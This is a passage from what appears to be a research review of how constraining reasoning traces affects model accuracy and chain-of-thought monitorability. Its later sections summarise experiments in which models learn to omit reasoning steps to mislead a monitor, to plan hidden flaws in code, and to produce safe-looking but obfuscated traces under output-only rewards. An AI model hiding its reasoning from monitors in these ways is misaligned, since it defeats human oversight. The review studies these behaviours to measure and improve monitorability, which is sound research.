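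The two models were equally good at the problems and followed instructions almost equally well, yet one lost 2 points and the other 17. If the loss depended only on the problems and the constraints, it should have been similar for both. Fu and colleagues observe that models fine-tuned on long traces tend to lose more than models trained with reinforcement learning, and suggest that limits of supervised fine-tuning may be responsible. The constraints seem to lower performance in most cases, but the model's training matters at least as much.

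### Fine-tuning on obedient traces

Kwon and colleagues also trained a model to follow instructions while reasoning. They gave GPT-OSS-20B prompts from a multilingual dataset, each with a randomly chosen ReasonIF instruction, and then altered its reasoning traces to comply. They used simple rules for capitals, commas, JSON and disclaimers, and GPT-4o for languages and word limits, cutting off any trace that was still too long. About 95% of the altered traces followed their instructions. Kwon and colleagues then fine-tuned all the model's weights on these 953 examples.

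| GPT-OSS-20B | Compliance rate in the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| After 238 examples | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| After all 953 examples | 0.44 | 0.68 |

In both runs, accuracy fell by about one point for every four points of compliance gained. An inherent cost would produce this steady tradeoff, but so would overfitting, in which a model learns features of the training examples that do not carry over to other problems. More training gives a model more opportunity to overfit, and the training prompts differed greatly from the test questions. Kwon and colleagues favour overfitting as the explanation.

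The shorter run is weak evidence because ReasonIF has only 300 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the 4-point fall runs from a 3-point gain to an 11-point loss. The 9-point fall is distinguishable from zero, with an interval from 2 to 16 points. Kwon and colleagues measured accuracy on prompts that contained the instructions, so both falls combine performance drift with the accuracy lost by following the instructions.

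### Private reasoning

The most detailed case for an inherent cost comes from research on privacy. Reasoning models often repeat sensitive details from a prompt in their traces, even when told not to, and an attacker can sometimes trick a model into revealing its trace in the answer. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, treated these leaks as a failure to follow instructions. They trained models to follow instructions unrelated to privacy while reasoning, then tested whether the models would also keep secrets out of their traces when told to.

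They built the training data from R1's responses to GSM8K problems. GPT-OSS-120B rewrote each trace to follow a random instruction that set a format (such as a dialogue or a bulleted plan), a style (such as the voice of Master Yoda), or a kind of reasoning (such as elimination). The smallest training set had 1,000 examples with instructions about the trace only. The 2,000-example set also included examples with instructions about the answer, and the 3,000-example set also included examples with instructions about both.

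Puerto and colleagues trained LoRA adapters for six models, four from Qwen3 (1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and two from Phi-4 (3.8 and 14 billion). For each model, they tried several settings and kept the adapter that best followed instructions in the reasoning trace and the one that best followed them in the answer. No single adapter did both well. For Qwen3-8B on MathIF, the adapter chosen for its traces raised the share of instructions followed in the trace from 37% to 62% but lowered the share followed in the answer from 60% to 37%.

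Their solution, staged decoding, uses both adapters in one response. The model writes its trace with the reasoning adapter, then the program swaps in the answer adapter and the model writes its answer. The swap takes about 13 milliseconds. With staged decoding, Qwen3-8B still followed 62% of instructions in its trace, and it followed 76% in its answer.

Puerto and colleagues tested how useful the models remained in three domains:

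- **MathIF**, without its GSM8K problems. Utility is the percentage of problems solved.
- **PasswordEval**, in which the model guards a piece of information and should reveal it only to a user who gives the right password. It must never repeat the password, or write the guarded information in its trace. Utility is how often it reveals the information when it should.
- **PEEP**, a set of 2,062 real conversations with chatbots that contain private details. Utility is a rating from 1 to 5 by another model, GPT-5 nano.

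The table gives utility for the original model, the reasoning adapter alone and staged decoding, in that order.

| Model | MathIF (%) | PasswordEval (%) | PEEP (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.3 / 13.9 / 14.8 | 56.0 / 47.1 / 57.0 | 3.28 / 2.95 / 3.62 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.8 / 24.0 / 21.8 | 78.4 / 56.0 / 61.6 | 3.98 / 3.64 / 3.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.0 / 16.6 / 22.9 | 80.1 / 59.6 / 80.6 | 4.29 / 3.78 / 3.97 |
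| Qwen3-14B | 45.0 / 29.2 / 28.0 | 73.3 / 78.8 / 83.1 | 4.28 / 3.99 / 4.20 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 34.9 / 16.7 / 19.6 | 64.4 / 57.9 / 59.8 | 2.96 / 2.70 / 2.80 |
| Phi-4 14B | 40.7 / 23.8 / 25.8 | 48.7 / 48.5 / 49.9 | 4.30 / 3.42 / 3.69 |

All six models lost between 13 and 19 points in mathematics with staged decoding. But on PasswordEval, staged decoding matched or improved on the original model in four cases. For Qwen3-8B, utility stayed level while the privacy score, the share of checks that found no leak, rose from 41% to 85%. Qwen3-14B's privacy score rose from 41% to 93%, and its utility rose by 10 points. Much of the utility gain may come from completing more responses, because about 12% of the original model's outputs lacked a trace or an answer and scored zero, while staged decoding produced no such outputs.

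Puerto and colleagues also measured the correlation between compliance in the trace and utility. It was −0.65 for mathematics, which was statistically significant, and −0.33 for PasswordEval and −0.24 for PEEP, which were not. They attribute these negative correlations to an inherent trade-off between reasoning and following instructions rather than to their method. They also say that overfitting to their small training set may explain part of the loss in utility, and that larger training pipelines could probably reduce that loss.

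### How much of the loss was inherent?

Staged decoding helps locate the source of the performance loss in mathematics. Qwen3-8B scored 41.0%, the same as the original model, when the answer adapter generated both the trace and the answer. It scored 22.9% when the reasoning adapter generated the trace and the answer adapter generated only the answer. The problem therefore lay mostly in the reasoning adapter's traces or in the answer adapter's ability to use them.

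The reasoning adapter did even worse on its own, at 16.6%, partly because it often failed to answer. About 122 of its 332 responses had no final answer, compared with about 17 for the original model. Staged decoding reduced the number of missing answers to 10 but recovered only about 6 of the 24 lost points, so missing answers explain only a minority of the loss.

The training examples are a more plausible explanation for the rest. They were solutions to easy problems, and the published samples are very short. One solves a problem about two sisters' ages in five lines of dialogue. A model that learns to write traces like these may stop reasoning too early on an olympiad problem, regardless of the format instruction. The same habit would do little harm on PasswordEval, where the model only has to check whether the user has given the password. In a published example from that test, Qwen3-14B's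 trace shrank from roughly ten sentences to three. Comparing the length of traces on MathIF before and after training would be a simple test of this explanation.

How much more obedient a model became was only weakly related to how much performance it lost, which is evidence against the view that obedience itself caused the loss. With staged decoding, Qwen3-1.7B followed only 7 points more of the instructions in its traces but lost 48% of its original mathematics score, while Qwen3-8B followed 25 points more and lost 44%. Much of the loss seems to have come with the training, regardless of how much obedience the model learned.

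The correlation of −0.65 cannot separate these causes either. According to Puerto and colleagues, the adapters with the most obedient traces were all trained on the smallest and narrowest set, 1,000 examples about the trace only, while the adapters that preserved accuracy hardly improved obedience in the trace. The correlation would therefore be negative whether obedience or that training set lowered accuracy.

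Puerto and colleagues ran all their models with weights compressed to 4 bits to save memory, which may have made the models more fragile. In a separate check on a Phi-4 reasoning model, 119 of 1,000 responses were malformed at 4 bits, compared with 35 at 16 bits. Compression alone cannot explain the losses, because the original models in the comparison were compressed too, but it may have weakened the models before any training. Fu and colleagues measured 66.4% accuracy for Qwen3-8B on all of MathIF. Even if the model solved every one of MathIF's GSM8K problems, it must have solved at least 57% of the others, well above the 41.0% that Puerto and colleagues recorded for the untrained model. The studies also used different sampling settings, so compression may not account for the whole gap.

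MathIF also keeps its instructions in the prompt, so the fall in accuracy, as with ReasonIF, combines performance drift with compliance cost. The view that the cost is inherent is mainly a claim about compliance cost. Testing the adapters on the same problems without instructions would separate compliance cost from drift.

One comparison in the same study isolates a cost of changing the trace without any training. RANA, a method from earlier research, lets the original model write its trace, replaces every private detail with a placeholder, and then has the model continue to its answer. The weights never change, so there can be no drift. Utility on PasswordEval still fell for five of the six models; for Qwen3-8B, it fell from 80.1% to 70.6%. Removing words from a finished trace can evidently remove something the answer depends on.

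But Qwen3-8B lost no utility on the same test when it used staged decoding and wrote a trace that left out most of the secrets from the start. RANA removed nearly every leak and staged decoding did not, so the comparison is not perfectly even. Still, it suggests that a model can sometimes learn to reason under a restriction that would hurt its performance if imposed afterwards. Puerto and colleagues cite Kwon's experiment among their evidence that the trade-off is inherent, although Kwon and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting. The loss would show an inherent cost in mathematics only if it persisted after training on hard problems with full-length traces, because then neither overfitting nor a habit of stopping early could explain it.

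## The view that the cost comes from the training method

The clearest performance losses so far followed supervised fine-tuning on small sets of whole reasoning traces. Kwon and colleagues used 953 traces in their experiment, and Puerto and colleagues used 1,000 to 3,000 in their privacy study. An instruction to avoid commas concerns only a few tokens in a long trace, but the fine-tuning trained the models to reproduce every token. If this extra imitation caused most of the loss, training only on the tokens that the instruction concerns should avoid most of it.

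### What imitation does to a model

A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Let $z_y$ be the score of the token that appears in the training example and $\pi(y)$ its probability. Supervised fine-tuning pushes that score up in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1-\pi(y).$$

If the model already gives the token a probability of 98%, the push is 0.02. At 1%, the push is 0.99, about fifty times as strong. A trace by a different model contains many tokens to which the trained model gives a low probability, and most of them reflect how the other model usually writes rather than the instruction.

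Tokens that a model samples from its own probabilities have no such effect on average. Improbable tokens get strong pushes but seldom turn up, and the pushes cancel:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Training on a model's own unselected text therefore leaves it roughly where it was. Selecting or correcting the text gives the training a direction.

Research on forgetting, the loss of skills that training did not target, broadly supports this account. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to "confident conflicts", tokens where the model is nearly certain of one continuation but the training example contains another. Excluding those tokens from training nearly eliminated forgetting on its benchmarks. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning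 for the same gain on the new task. Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own responses, so it tends to keep the model close to the original. In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), however, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting.

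Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, applied the idea to a simple requirement that the reasoning trace be short. They had a model answer each question several times, kept the correct responses of no more than 3,500 tokens, fine-tuned the model on those, and sampled again from the updated model. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the average response length fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, responses became 70% shorter and accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.8%.

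When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on older samples, refreshing the training set only once for every 50 steps' worth of questions, accuracy on MATH-500 fell substantially and the responses shortened less. Training on the model's own words is also not enough. TokenSkip, an earlier method that Zhao and colleagues tested for comparison, fine-tunes a model on its own traces after deleting the tokens that seem unimportant. It reduced the smaller model's average accuracy from 59.0% to 28.7%, perhaps because the model would never have written a trace with words missing.

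### Edit-based training

Yakovleva and colleagues designed a method that corrects a trace while the model is still writing it and trains only on the corrections. It has five steps:

1. The model samples a response to a prompt that contains a reasoning instruction.
2. An editor finds the first place where the trace violates the instruction. Scripts do this for capitals, commas and word limits, and GPT-5 does it for languages, disclaimers and malformed JSON.
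3. The editor proposes a minimal replacement. The corrected span starts at the first token that differs from the original, and it grows only while the model would otherwise return to its old wording. On average it is shorter than two tokens.
4. The model resumes writing from the corrected text, and the editor looks for the next violation. If ten rounds do not produce a compliant response, the example is dropped.
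5. Training raises the probability of the corrected spans and of nothing else.

If the instruction is to reason in Chinese and answer in English, but the model begins its trace in English, the editor replaces the opening with a Chinese token or two. The model may need a few such corrections before it continues in Chinese on its own. If it then writes the answer in Chinese too, one more correction switches it to English. For a word limit, the editor ends the reasoning when the trace reaches the limit. The editor also makes the model continue if the trace has used less than a fifth of the limit, to discourage it from complying by barely reasoning.

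Let $s_k$ be the prompt and all the text up to violation $k$, and let $y_k^{\star}$ be the replacement. The edit loss is

$$\ell_{\text{edit}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_k}\left[-\log \pi(y_k^{\star} \mid s_k)\right].$$

The first term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, computed only on the corrected spans. Yakovleva and colleagues add a second term, the KL divergence between the trained model and the original one, on the text the model wrote after each correction. Each term is an average over its own tokens, and the two have equal weight. Together they train the model to make the correction and then continue from the corrected text as the original model would have.

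The KL term may be important, because many corrections are probably confident conflicts. For example, an instruction to reason in Chinese conflicts with Qwen3-32B's fixed pattern of opening with "Okay". Edit-based training therefore makes strong updates on the kind of token that *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* identifies as a cause of forgetting. But it does so at very few positions, and always with the instruction in the prompt, so the model can learn to behave differently only when the instruction is present.

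The method has two versions. In the offline version, the editor corrects a fixed set of responses from the original model, and training uses that set throughout. In the online version, the editor corrects new responses that the model produces as it learns, so the corrections address its current mistakes.

### Results on Qwen3-32B

Yakovleva and colleagues compared both versions with three other kinds of training, using LoRA adapters and the six ReasonIF instruction types throughout:

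- **SFT on own traces** used the same corrected traces as the offline version but trained on every token of them.
- **SFT on GPT-5** used complete compliant responses by GPT-5, with a KL penalty on a separate set of general instructions.
- **GRPO** rewarded the model for compliance only.

The new prompts come from a multilingual dataset. The unseen instructions require a draft answer between tags, a fixed sequence of labelled sections, or a comparison of two approaches. For the two accuracy columns, Yakovleva and colleagues removed the reasoning instruction from the prompt. All figures are percentages.

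| Training | Compliance: ReasonIF | Compliance: new prompts | Compliance: unseen instructions | Accuracy: ReasonIF tasks | Accuracy: IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 21 | 2 | 96 | 61 |
| SFT on own traces | 40 | 57 | 5 | 97 | 61 |
| SFT on GPT-5 | 92 | 97 | 63 | 94 | 43 |
| GRPO | 64 | 80 | 30 | 91 | 60 |
| Offline edits | 87 | 97 | 68 | 95 | 57 |
| Online edits | 97 | 95 | 34 | 95 | 59 |

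Each row for a trained model shows the mean of three training runs. The standard deviation between runs was at most 3 points, with three exceptions. It was 6 points for GRPO's compliance on ReasonIF, 10 for GRPO's compliance on unseen instructions, and 9 for the online version's compliance on unseen instructions.

The comparison between SFT on GPT-5 and online edits is the best evidence for the view that the training method causes the performance loss. The two methods produced nearly the same obedience, but SFT on GPT-5 lowered scores on olympiad problems by 18 points, while online edits lowered them by 2. A model can evidently learn to obey these instructions without a large loss. The 2-point loss may be noise, although a test with 400 problems could also miss a true loss of several points.

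Yakovleva and colleagues attribute the 18-point drop to the mismatch between GPT-5's reasoning and Qwen3's own. Another possible explanation is that the examples were too short. OpenAI does not release GPT-5's raw reasoning, so the examples were presumably reasoning that GPT-5 wrote out as ordinary text. If they were much shorter than Qwen3's reasoning, the model may have learned to stop reasoning too early, as Puerto's adapters may have done. Under either explanation, the drop would come from the training examples, not from following instructions.

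The row for SFT on own traces complicates the argument, because this method also trained the model to imitate whole traces, in this case its own corrected ones, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The offline version trained on the same traces but supervised far fewer tokens, and it scored 4 points lower on IMO-AnswerBench, though a difference of that size is near the limit of what the test can detect. The important factor for accuracy therefore seems to be whose traces the model imitates.

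Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, found a similar pattern in programming. Training Qwen3-8B on whole responses by GPT-OSS-120B lowered its score on one test from 55.1% to 41.3%. Training it on responses in which GPT-OSS-120B supplied only the substance and Qwen3-8B supplied the connecting phrases raised the score from 55.1% to 62.9%. Training on reasoning that Qwen3-8B wrote itself, while shown a reference answer from the larger model, still lowered the score to 51.5%.

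Accuracy fell by 9 points in the experiment by Kwon and colleagues, even though it also started from the model's own traces. This may be because Kwon and colleagues altered the traces after the model had finished them. Putting a finished trace into capitals with a script turns nearly every token into one that the model would not have written. Yakovleva and colleagues let the model continue after each correction, so most of the text in capitals was the model's own. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different models and Kwon and colleagues tested accuracy with the instruction in the prompt.

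Imitating another model's traces does not always visibly harm a model. In their study of reasoning-trace collapse, Twist and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on chemistry examples with traces written by GPT-5-mini. Qwen3-8B's performance on school mathematics and programming barely changed, and it kept writing valid traces. The same recipe reduced Olmo-3-7B's rate of valid traces on school mathematics to 22%. Qwen3-8B might have shown more damage on olympiad problems, because the school problems are easy for it. On the easy ReasonIF questions, SFT on GPT-5 also lowered Qwen3-32B's score by only 2 points.

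Narrow supervision made a much clearer difference to compliance. The offline version reached 87% on ReasonIF, while SFT on the same traces reached 40%. If a 2,000-token trace contains three corrections of two tokens each, those six tokens are 0.3% of what SFT trains on, and most of the rest is text the model would have written anyway. Edit-based training gives those six tokens half the weight of the loss. The gap was widest for word limits, where SFT reached 7% and the offline version 99.9%, because a single correction at the end of the trace decides whether it complies.

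### Why rewarding compliance did worse

GRPO learned only from a reward for each response that complied, without corrections. Qwen3-32B trained with GRPO never produced a compliant trace for JSON formatting. It had also scored zero on that instruction before training, so probably every response in a group failed and GRPO had no training signal. Compliance with the capitals instruction also started at zero, but the three runs ended with a mean of 38% and a standard deviation of 29 points, presumably because some runs came upon compliant traces early and others did not. On Nemotron, the second model that Yakovleva and colleagues trained, GRPO raised overall compliance only from 8% to 13%, while online edits raised it to 96%.

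After GRPO, accuracy also fell more on the ReasonIF tasks (5 points) than on the olympiad problems (1 point), whereas SFT on GPT-5 showed the reverse pattern. The reward ignored whether answers were right, so the model could have become careless on the kinds of question used in training but not on olympiad problems, though Yakovleva and colleagues did not investigate this. This run is also not a fair test of the view that the cost is inherent, because correct answers were not rewarded.

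### What the evidence leaves open

Online editing gave the highest compliance on ReasonIF but transferred poorly to unseen instructions, scoring 34% against the offline version's 68%. Yakovleva and colleagues suggest that once the online version has fixed the first violations, its new corrections focus on the remaining mistakes within the six trained types. The offline version keeps correcting the full range of the original model's failures. A developer who wants a model to follow reasoning instructions in general therefore has some reason to prefer the offline version, despite its lower score on olympiad problems.

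The KL term explains much of the offline version's transfer. Without it, compliance on unseen instructions fell from 68% to 30%, while compliance on ReasonIF fell only from 87% to 85%. Yakovleva and colleagues report only compliance for this comparison, so it is unclear how much the KL term also protected mathematical ability. In SFT on GPT-5, the KL penalty covered general instructions but not the reasoning problems themselves, which could explain part of the difference between 43% and 59%.

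The accuracy tests were also narrow. They used one model, Qwen3-32B, on mathematics and science questions, and did not include programming or long tasks with tools. All six trained instructions are simple enough for a program to check, and most concern the surface of the text.

A larger gap is that both accuracy columns measure performance drift, not compliance cost. They do not show how well the trained model solves an olympiad problem while reasoning entirely in capitals or within a word limit. The results are therefore compatible with the view that the cost is inherent, which predicts a loss under such constraints. They do count against the idea that making a model controllable must damage its ordinary work.

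### Editing for better answers

Edit-based training can also teach a procedure meant to improve the answer. In the IFEval experiment, Yakovleva and colleagues used the online version to train Qwen3-32B to draft, review and revise. The editor, GPT-5.4, restored the format and also corrected reviews that missed a violation and drafts that still contained one. The trained model followed the procedure in 92% of responses.

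When a prompt had one requirement, of a kind used in training, the training and the instruction together raised the share of requirements satisfied by 11 percentage points (95% interval ±8). Obeying a reasoning instruction can therefore improve performance when the instruction asks for something useful. When a prompt had several requirements, the share for trained kinds rose only from 81% to 85%. For untrained kinds, the share fell from 93% to 91% with one requirement and from 90% to 88% with several, but neither fall was clearly larger than noise. All these figures come from a single training run.

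Detection was the weak point. The model flagged and revised only 18% of the 631 first drafts that violated a requirement, and 62% of those revisions succeeded. The procedure therefore repaired about 70 drafts, or 11% of the faulty ones, which seems too few to explain the 7 points that the instruction contributed to that gain. Either the repairs were concentrated on those kinds, or the instruction also led the model to write better first drafts.

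Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *InT* to improve mathematical accuracy directly. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model compares its own failed solution with a correct one, finds its first wrong step and writes a replacement for that step alone. On 334 problems that the model had failed 128 times in a row, it reached a correct answer in 0.07% of attempts when it continued from the wrong step and in 1.56% when it continued from the replacement. The number of problems solved at least once rose from 29 to 80. This suggests that a local correction can redirect the rest of a trace, which edit-based training also relies on. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the text up to and including each replacement and applied reinforcement learning, which together raised its score on IMO-AnswerBench by nearly 14%. They were aiming for correct answers rather than obedience,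 so their result is little evidence of how much control reduces performance, but it shows that fine-tuning on corrected traces need not damage mathematical ability.

### Control without training

If the training method causes the loss, controlling a model's reasoning without training it should not reduce performance. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) provide a test of this in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, although their aim was to stop models from reasoning for too long. They limited the output of seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to 32,000 tokens and tested them in six settings. Four involved writing programs, and two involved answering questions about the inputs or outputs of short functions. An overflow is a response that uses all 32,000 tokens on reasoning and never reaches an answer.

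Overflow was rare on simple programming tasks for most models but common on competition problems, where some models overflowed more than half the time. About 94% of the overflowing traces were stuck repeating the same text. Overflowing responses score zero, so a model that often overflows can gain a lot from shorter reasoning.

Twist and colleagues first tried adding an instruction to the prompt. One version asked for brief reasoning, another for no more than 8,000 tokens of it, and a third, the "aspects" prompt, for a short look at matters such as inputs and edge cases in place of step-by-step reasoning. The effects varied widely between models:

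- Qwen3-8B overflowed on 21.4% of tasks by default and on 3.6% with the aspects prompt, at similar accuracy.
- OpenReason-7B overflowed more often with every prompt they tried.
- Qwen3-32B, which seldom overflowed to begin with, lost 17 to 19 percentage points of accuracy with the brief and aspects prompts.

Without any additional training, Qwen3-32B's loss comes entirely from complying with the instructions, and it is about as large as the loss from SFT on GPT-5, though on different tasks. The model probably needed the reasoning it left out. When Twist and colleagues turned reasoning off, Qwen3-32B lost 25 and 30 points on the two sets of competition problems. It kept most of its accuracy under the prompt with the 8,000-token limit, but that prompt had little effect on the length of most models' reasoning, so Qwen3-32B may have avoided the loss by not obeying.

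Twist and colleagues also enforced a limit directly. If a model was still reasoning after a set number of tokens, they inserted the marker that ends the trace, which forced the model to answer. With a suitable limit, CodeReason-7B's accuracy rose by almost 20 points, because many responses that would have overflowed now contained a program. OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning. These figures somewhat overstate the method's benefit, since Twist and colleagues chose the best limit for each model after seeing the results.

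With a generous enough cutoff, Qwen3-32B matched or slightly exceeded its normal accuracy, but asking it to be brief lowered its accuracy. A cutoff leaves the model's reasoning unchanged until the limit is reached, whereas a request for brevity can change the reasoning from the first sentence. Yakovleva and colleagues trained the same model to obey word limits, but they tested its accuracy only with the limit removed, so it is still unknown whether such training would reduce the 17 to 19 point loss.

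## The view that monitorable reasoning can cost little or nothing

When a problem is too hard to solve without written working, the model and the monitor both need that working in the trace. Leaving out a necessary step makes a correct answer less likely, so training for correct answers should also keep the step in. On this view, developers can often have readable reasoning with little or no loss in performance, and the risk is mainly in tasks the model can do without written working.

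In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that hiding reasoning steps can reduce a model's accuracy. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to solve simple equations, which it learned to do almost perfectly. When they also rewarded it for traces that made a monitor expect a wrong answer, the model left out some of the steps and its accuracy fell to about 60%. But a 7-billion-parameter model misled the monitor almost completely without a comparable loss, presumably because it could do the missing steps without writing them down. The accuracy loss that deters a model from leaving out steps therefore depends on how hard the task is for that model, and it shrinks as models improve.

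A trace that the model needs can also be uninformative about what the monitor is looking for. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the trace, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property of interest. The mutual information $I(O;Z\mid X)$ measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output, for someone who already knows the prompt. If $Y$ depends only on the prompt and the output, Anwar and colleagues show that this information has two parts:

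$$\underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the output}} = \underbrace{I(Y;Z\mid X)}_{\text{about the property}} + \underbrace{I(O;Z\mid X,Y)}_{\text{everything else}}.$$

A trace might show which algorithm a program will use but not whether the program cheats on its tests. The left side is then positive, even though the trace doesn't help a monitor detect cheating.

### Gains from ordinary reinforcement learning

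If useful reasoning tends to be readable, ordinary RLVR might improve monitorability even when nobody is aiming for it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tested this in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* on Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They trained both with GRPO for 800 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following or mixtures of these. They rewarded only task success and the use of reasoning markers.

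They scored monitorability with g-mean². In most tests, they added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and Qwen2.5-32B judged from the response whether the hint had influenced it. The table shows the average change for the two models on science, programming and some general questions.

| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.15 | 0.09 |
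| Everything except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Monitorability rose early in every row, although taking the best score from the first 300 steps inflates the gains somewhat. It then mostly stopped improving, and some of the gains were lost. The average also hides declines. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on programming.

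Instruction-following data seemed to help most. Adding it to the mixture raised the peak score from 0.542 to 0.633 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.420 to 0.500 for the smaller model. Training on it in a separate final stage raised the peaks to 0.639 and 0.566, but those runs lasted 1,200 steps instead of 800, so part of the gain could come from longer training. But among models that had not trained on such data, those better at following instructions were no more monitorable, and sometimes less.

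Capability rose in most of these runs, so monitorability and performance can improve together, but the link between them was weak and inconsistent. For the smaller model, accuracy and monitorability were positively correlated in mathematics and often negatively correlated elsewhere. For Qwen3-4B, the correlation was negative in mathematics and positive in programming. This is evidence against a general trade-off, but developers also can't rely on better performance to bring better monitorability.

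Capability rose except when training used instructions alone, which substantially reduced the 1.5-billion-parameter model's performance. Xiong and colleagues describe the resulting model as highly monitorable, although its peak score of 0.388 was below the 0.420 that the same base model reached on the mixture without instructions. For this base model, at least, instruction data was more useful as part of a broader mixture.

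Xiong and colleagues found a small trade-off between monitorability and performance when they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with different limits on response length. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 0.34 with 6,144 and 0.29 with 8,192, while performance was slightly better with the longer limits. They suggest that long responses encourage diffuse reasoning that is harder to monitor. Their experiment varied the limit during training, whereas OpenAI's results on reasoning length concern how much a model reasons during testing.

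Problem difficulty had a larger effect. Training on easy and mixed problems gave average scores of 0.39 and 0.36, but training on hard problems gave 0.21 and much lower performance. The model rarely solved the hard problems, so it had few successes to learn from.

Harder test problems also lowered monitorability, which doesn't fit the argument that difficulty forces a model to write out its reasoning. The hints may explain the discrepancy, because a model that can't solve a problem may take the hinted answer instead of working one out, and write little about why.

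### How far to trust the measured gains

Hint tests can also overstate how much a monitor has learned about the model's reasoning. Xiong and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to earlier text as it writes. Their more monitorable models attended more to the prompt, which contained the hint, and attended less to the trace when writing their answers. A trace might therefore mention the hint but have little effect on the answer.

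The paper checked for this by changing the conclusion at the end of a trace and testing whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, this measure agreed well with g-mean² on most tasks, so the gains were probably real. For the smaller model, it agreed in mathematics but less consistently on general questions, so the gains are less certain.

The formula for g-mean² also leaves it uncertain how many of the answers caused by the hint were flagged. In the earlier example of a hint test, the monitor flagged 60% of the hinted answers and had a sensitivity score of 0.85. In 100 attempts with the hint, the model gave the hinted answer 85 times, at least 60 of them because of the hint, and the monitor flagged 51 of the 85. The score counts all 51 flags as falling on those 60 answers. But 25 of the flags could fall on answers that the model would have given anyway, in which case the monitor flagged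 only 26 of the 60, or 43%.

In *Learning to Be Monitored*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that the usual score is an upper bound of this kind and derive the matching lower bound. They also trained models with three methods intended to make traces describe the influence of hints and other additions to the prompt. Scores based on each bound generally improved, but in one test of Qwen3.5-4B the upper-bound score rose by 12 points while the lower-bound score fell by 6. A rise in g-mean² is therefore much more convincing when the lower bound rises too.

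### When a reward on the trace does harm

Xiong and colleagues rewarded little about the trace beyond its markers. Developers who want to reward its content need some way to predict the effect on monitorability, and one framework does this by comparing the reward on the trace with the reward on the output:

- **Aligned:** a trace that earns a high reward also helps the model produce a better output. A reward for sound reasoning steps is an example.
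- **Orthogonal:** at least one kind of trace can earn a high reward and also accurately describe the work that the output needs. A model that must reason in capitals can still write, in capitals, that it intends to cheat.
- **In conflict:** a trace that earns a high reward cannot describe the work that earns a high reward for the output.

In one test of the framework, a model had to track a sequence of coin flips and report the final state. A length penalty conflicted with this task because it left too little room to track the coin clearly, so the model used ambiguous abbreviations. In the other test, a monitor checked for signs that a model was planning to put a hidden flaw in its code.

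In both settings, as predicted, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under aligned and orthogonal ones. Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to learn, which may explain why some earlier experiments that put pressure on traces found no loss of monitorability.

The framework predicts changes in monitorability, but it also has implications for performance. An aligned reward should improve the output. With a conflicting reward, the model must give up some of one reward or stop describing its work. An orthogonal reward requires no loss of monitorability, but it could still reduce accuracy. For example, DeepSeek's language reward slightly lowered coding performance, though a trace in a single language can still describe any method.

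Two purpose-built tasks are also a limited test of the framework, which assumes that the trace is readable and contains the reasoning that matters. It can be hard to know in advance which category a reward belongs to, since a length penalty might leave room for a complete trace if it is mild but not if it is severe.

### How rewards on the output reach the trace

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) shows that reasoning traces can become less informative even when a developer tries to avoid conflict by rewarding only the output.

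The same weights produce the reasoning trace and the output, so a model that learns to make its outputs look safe may generalise and make its traces look safe too.

A model writes its reasoning trace before its output, and each token depends on the tokens before it, so a safe-looking trace can make a safe-looking output more likely. When that output earns a reward, trajectory-level methods such as GRPO also reinforce the trace, even though the monitor that assigned the reward checked only the output.

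Drori and colleagues introduce two mitigations for these problems and report a Pareto improvement over regular training, meaning that at least one of monitorability and task performance improved and neither got worse. This directly supports the view that monitorability need not reduce performance. However, the regular training had already damaged the traces, so the result shows that developers can repair this damage without losing performance, but not that every improvement in monitorability would preserve performance.

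### Rewarding informative traces

Anwar and colleagues reward the trace for being informative about the output. Their method needs no labels that identify bad behaviour, and it uses the group of 16 responses that GRPO already samples for each prompt. For response $i$, with trace $z_i$ and output $o_i$, they estimate

$$\hat I_i = \log \pi(o_i\mid z_i,x) - \log\left(\frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16}\pi(o_i\mid z_k,x)\right).$$

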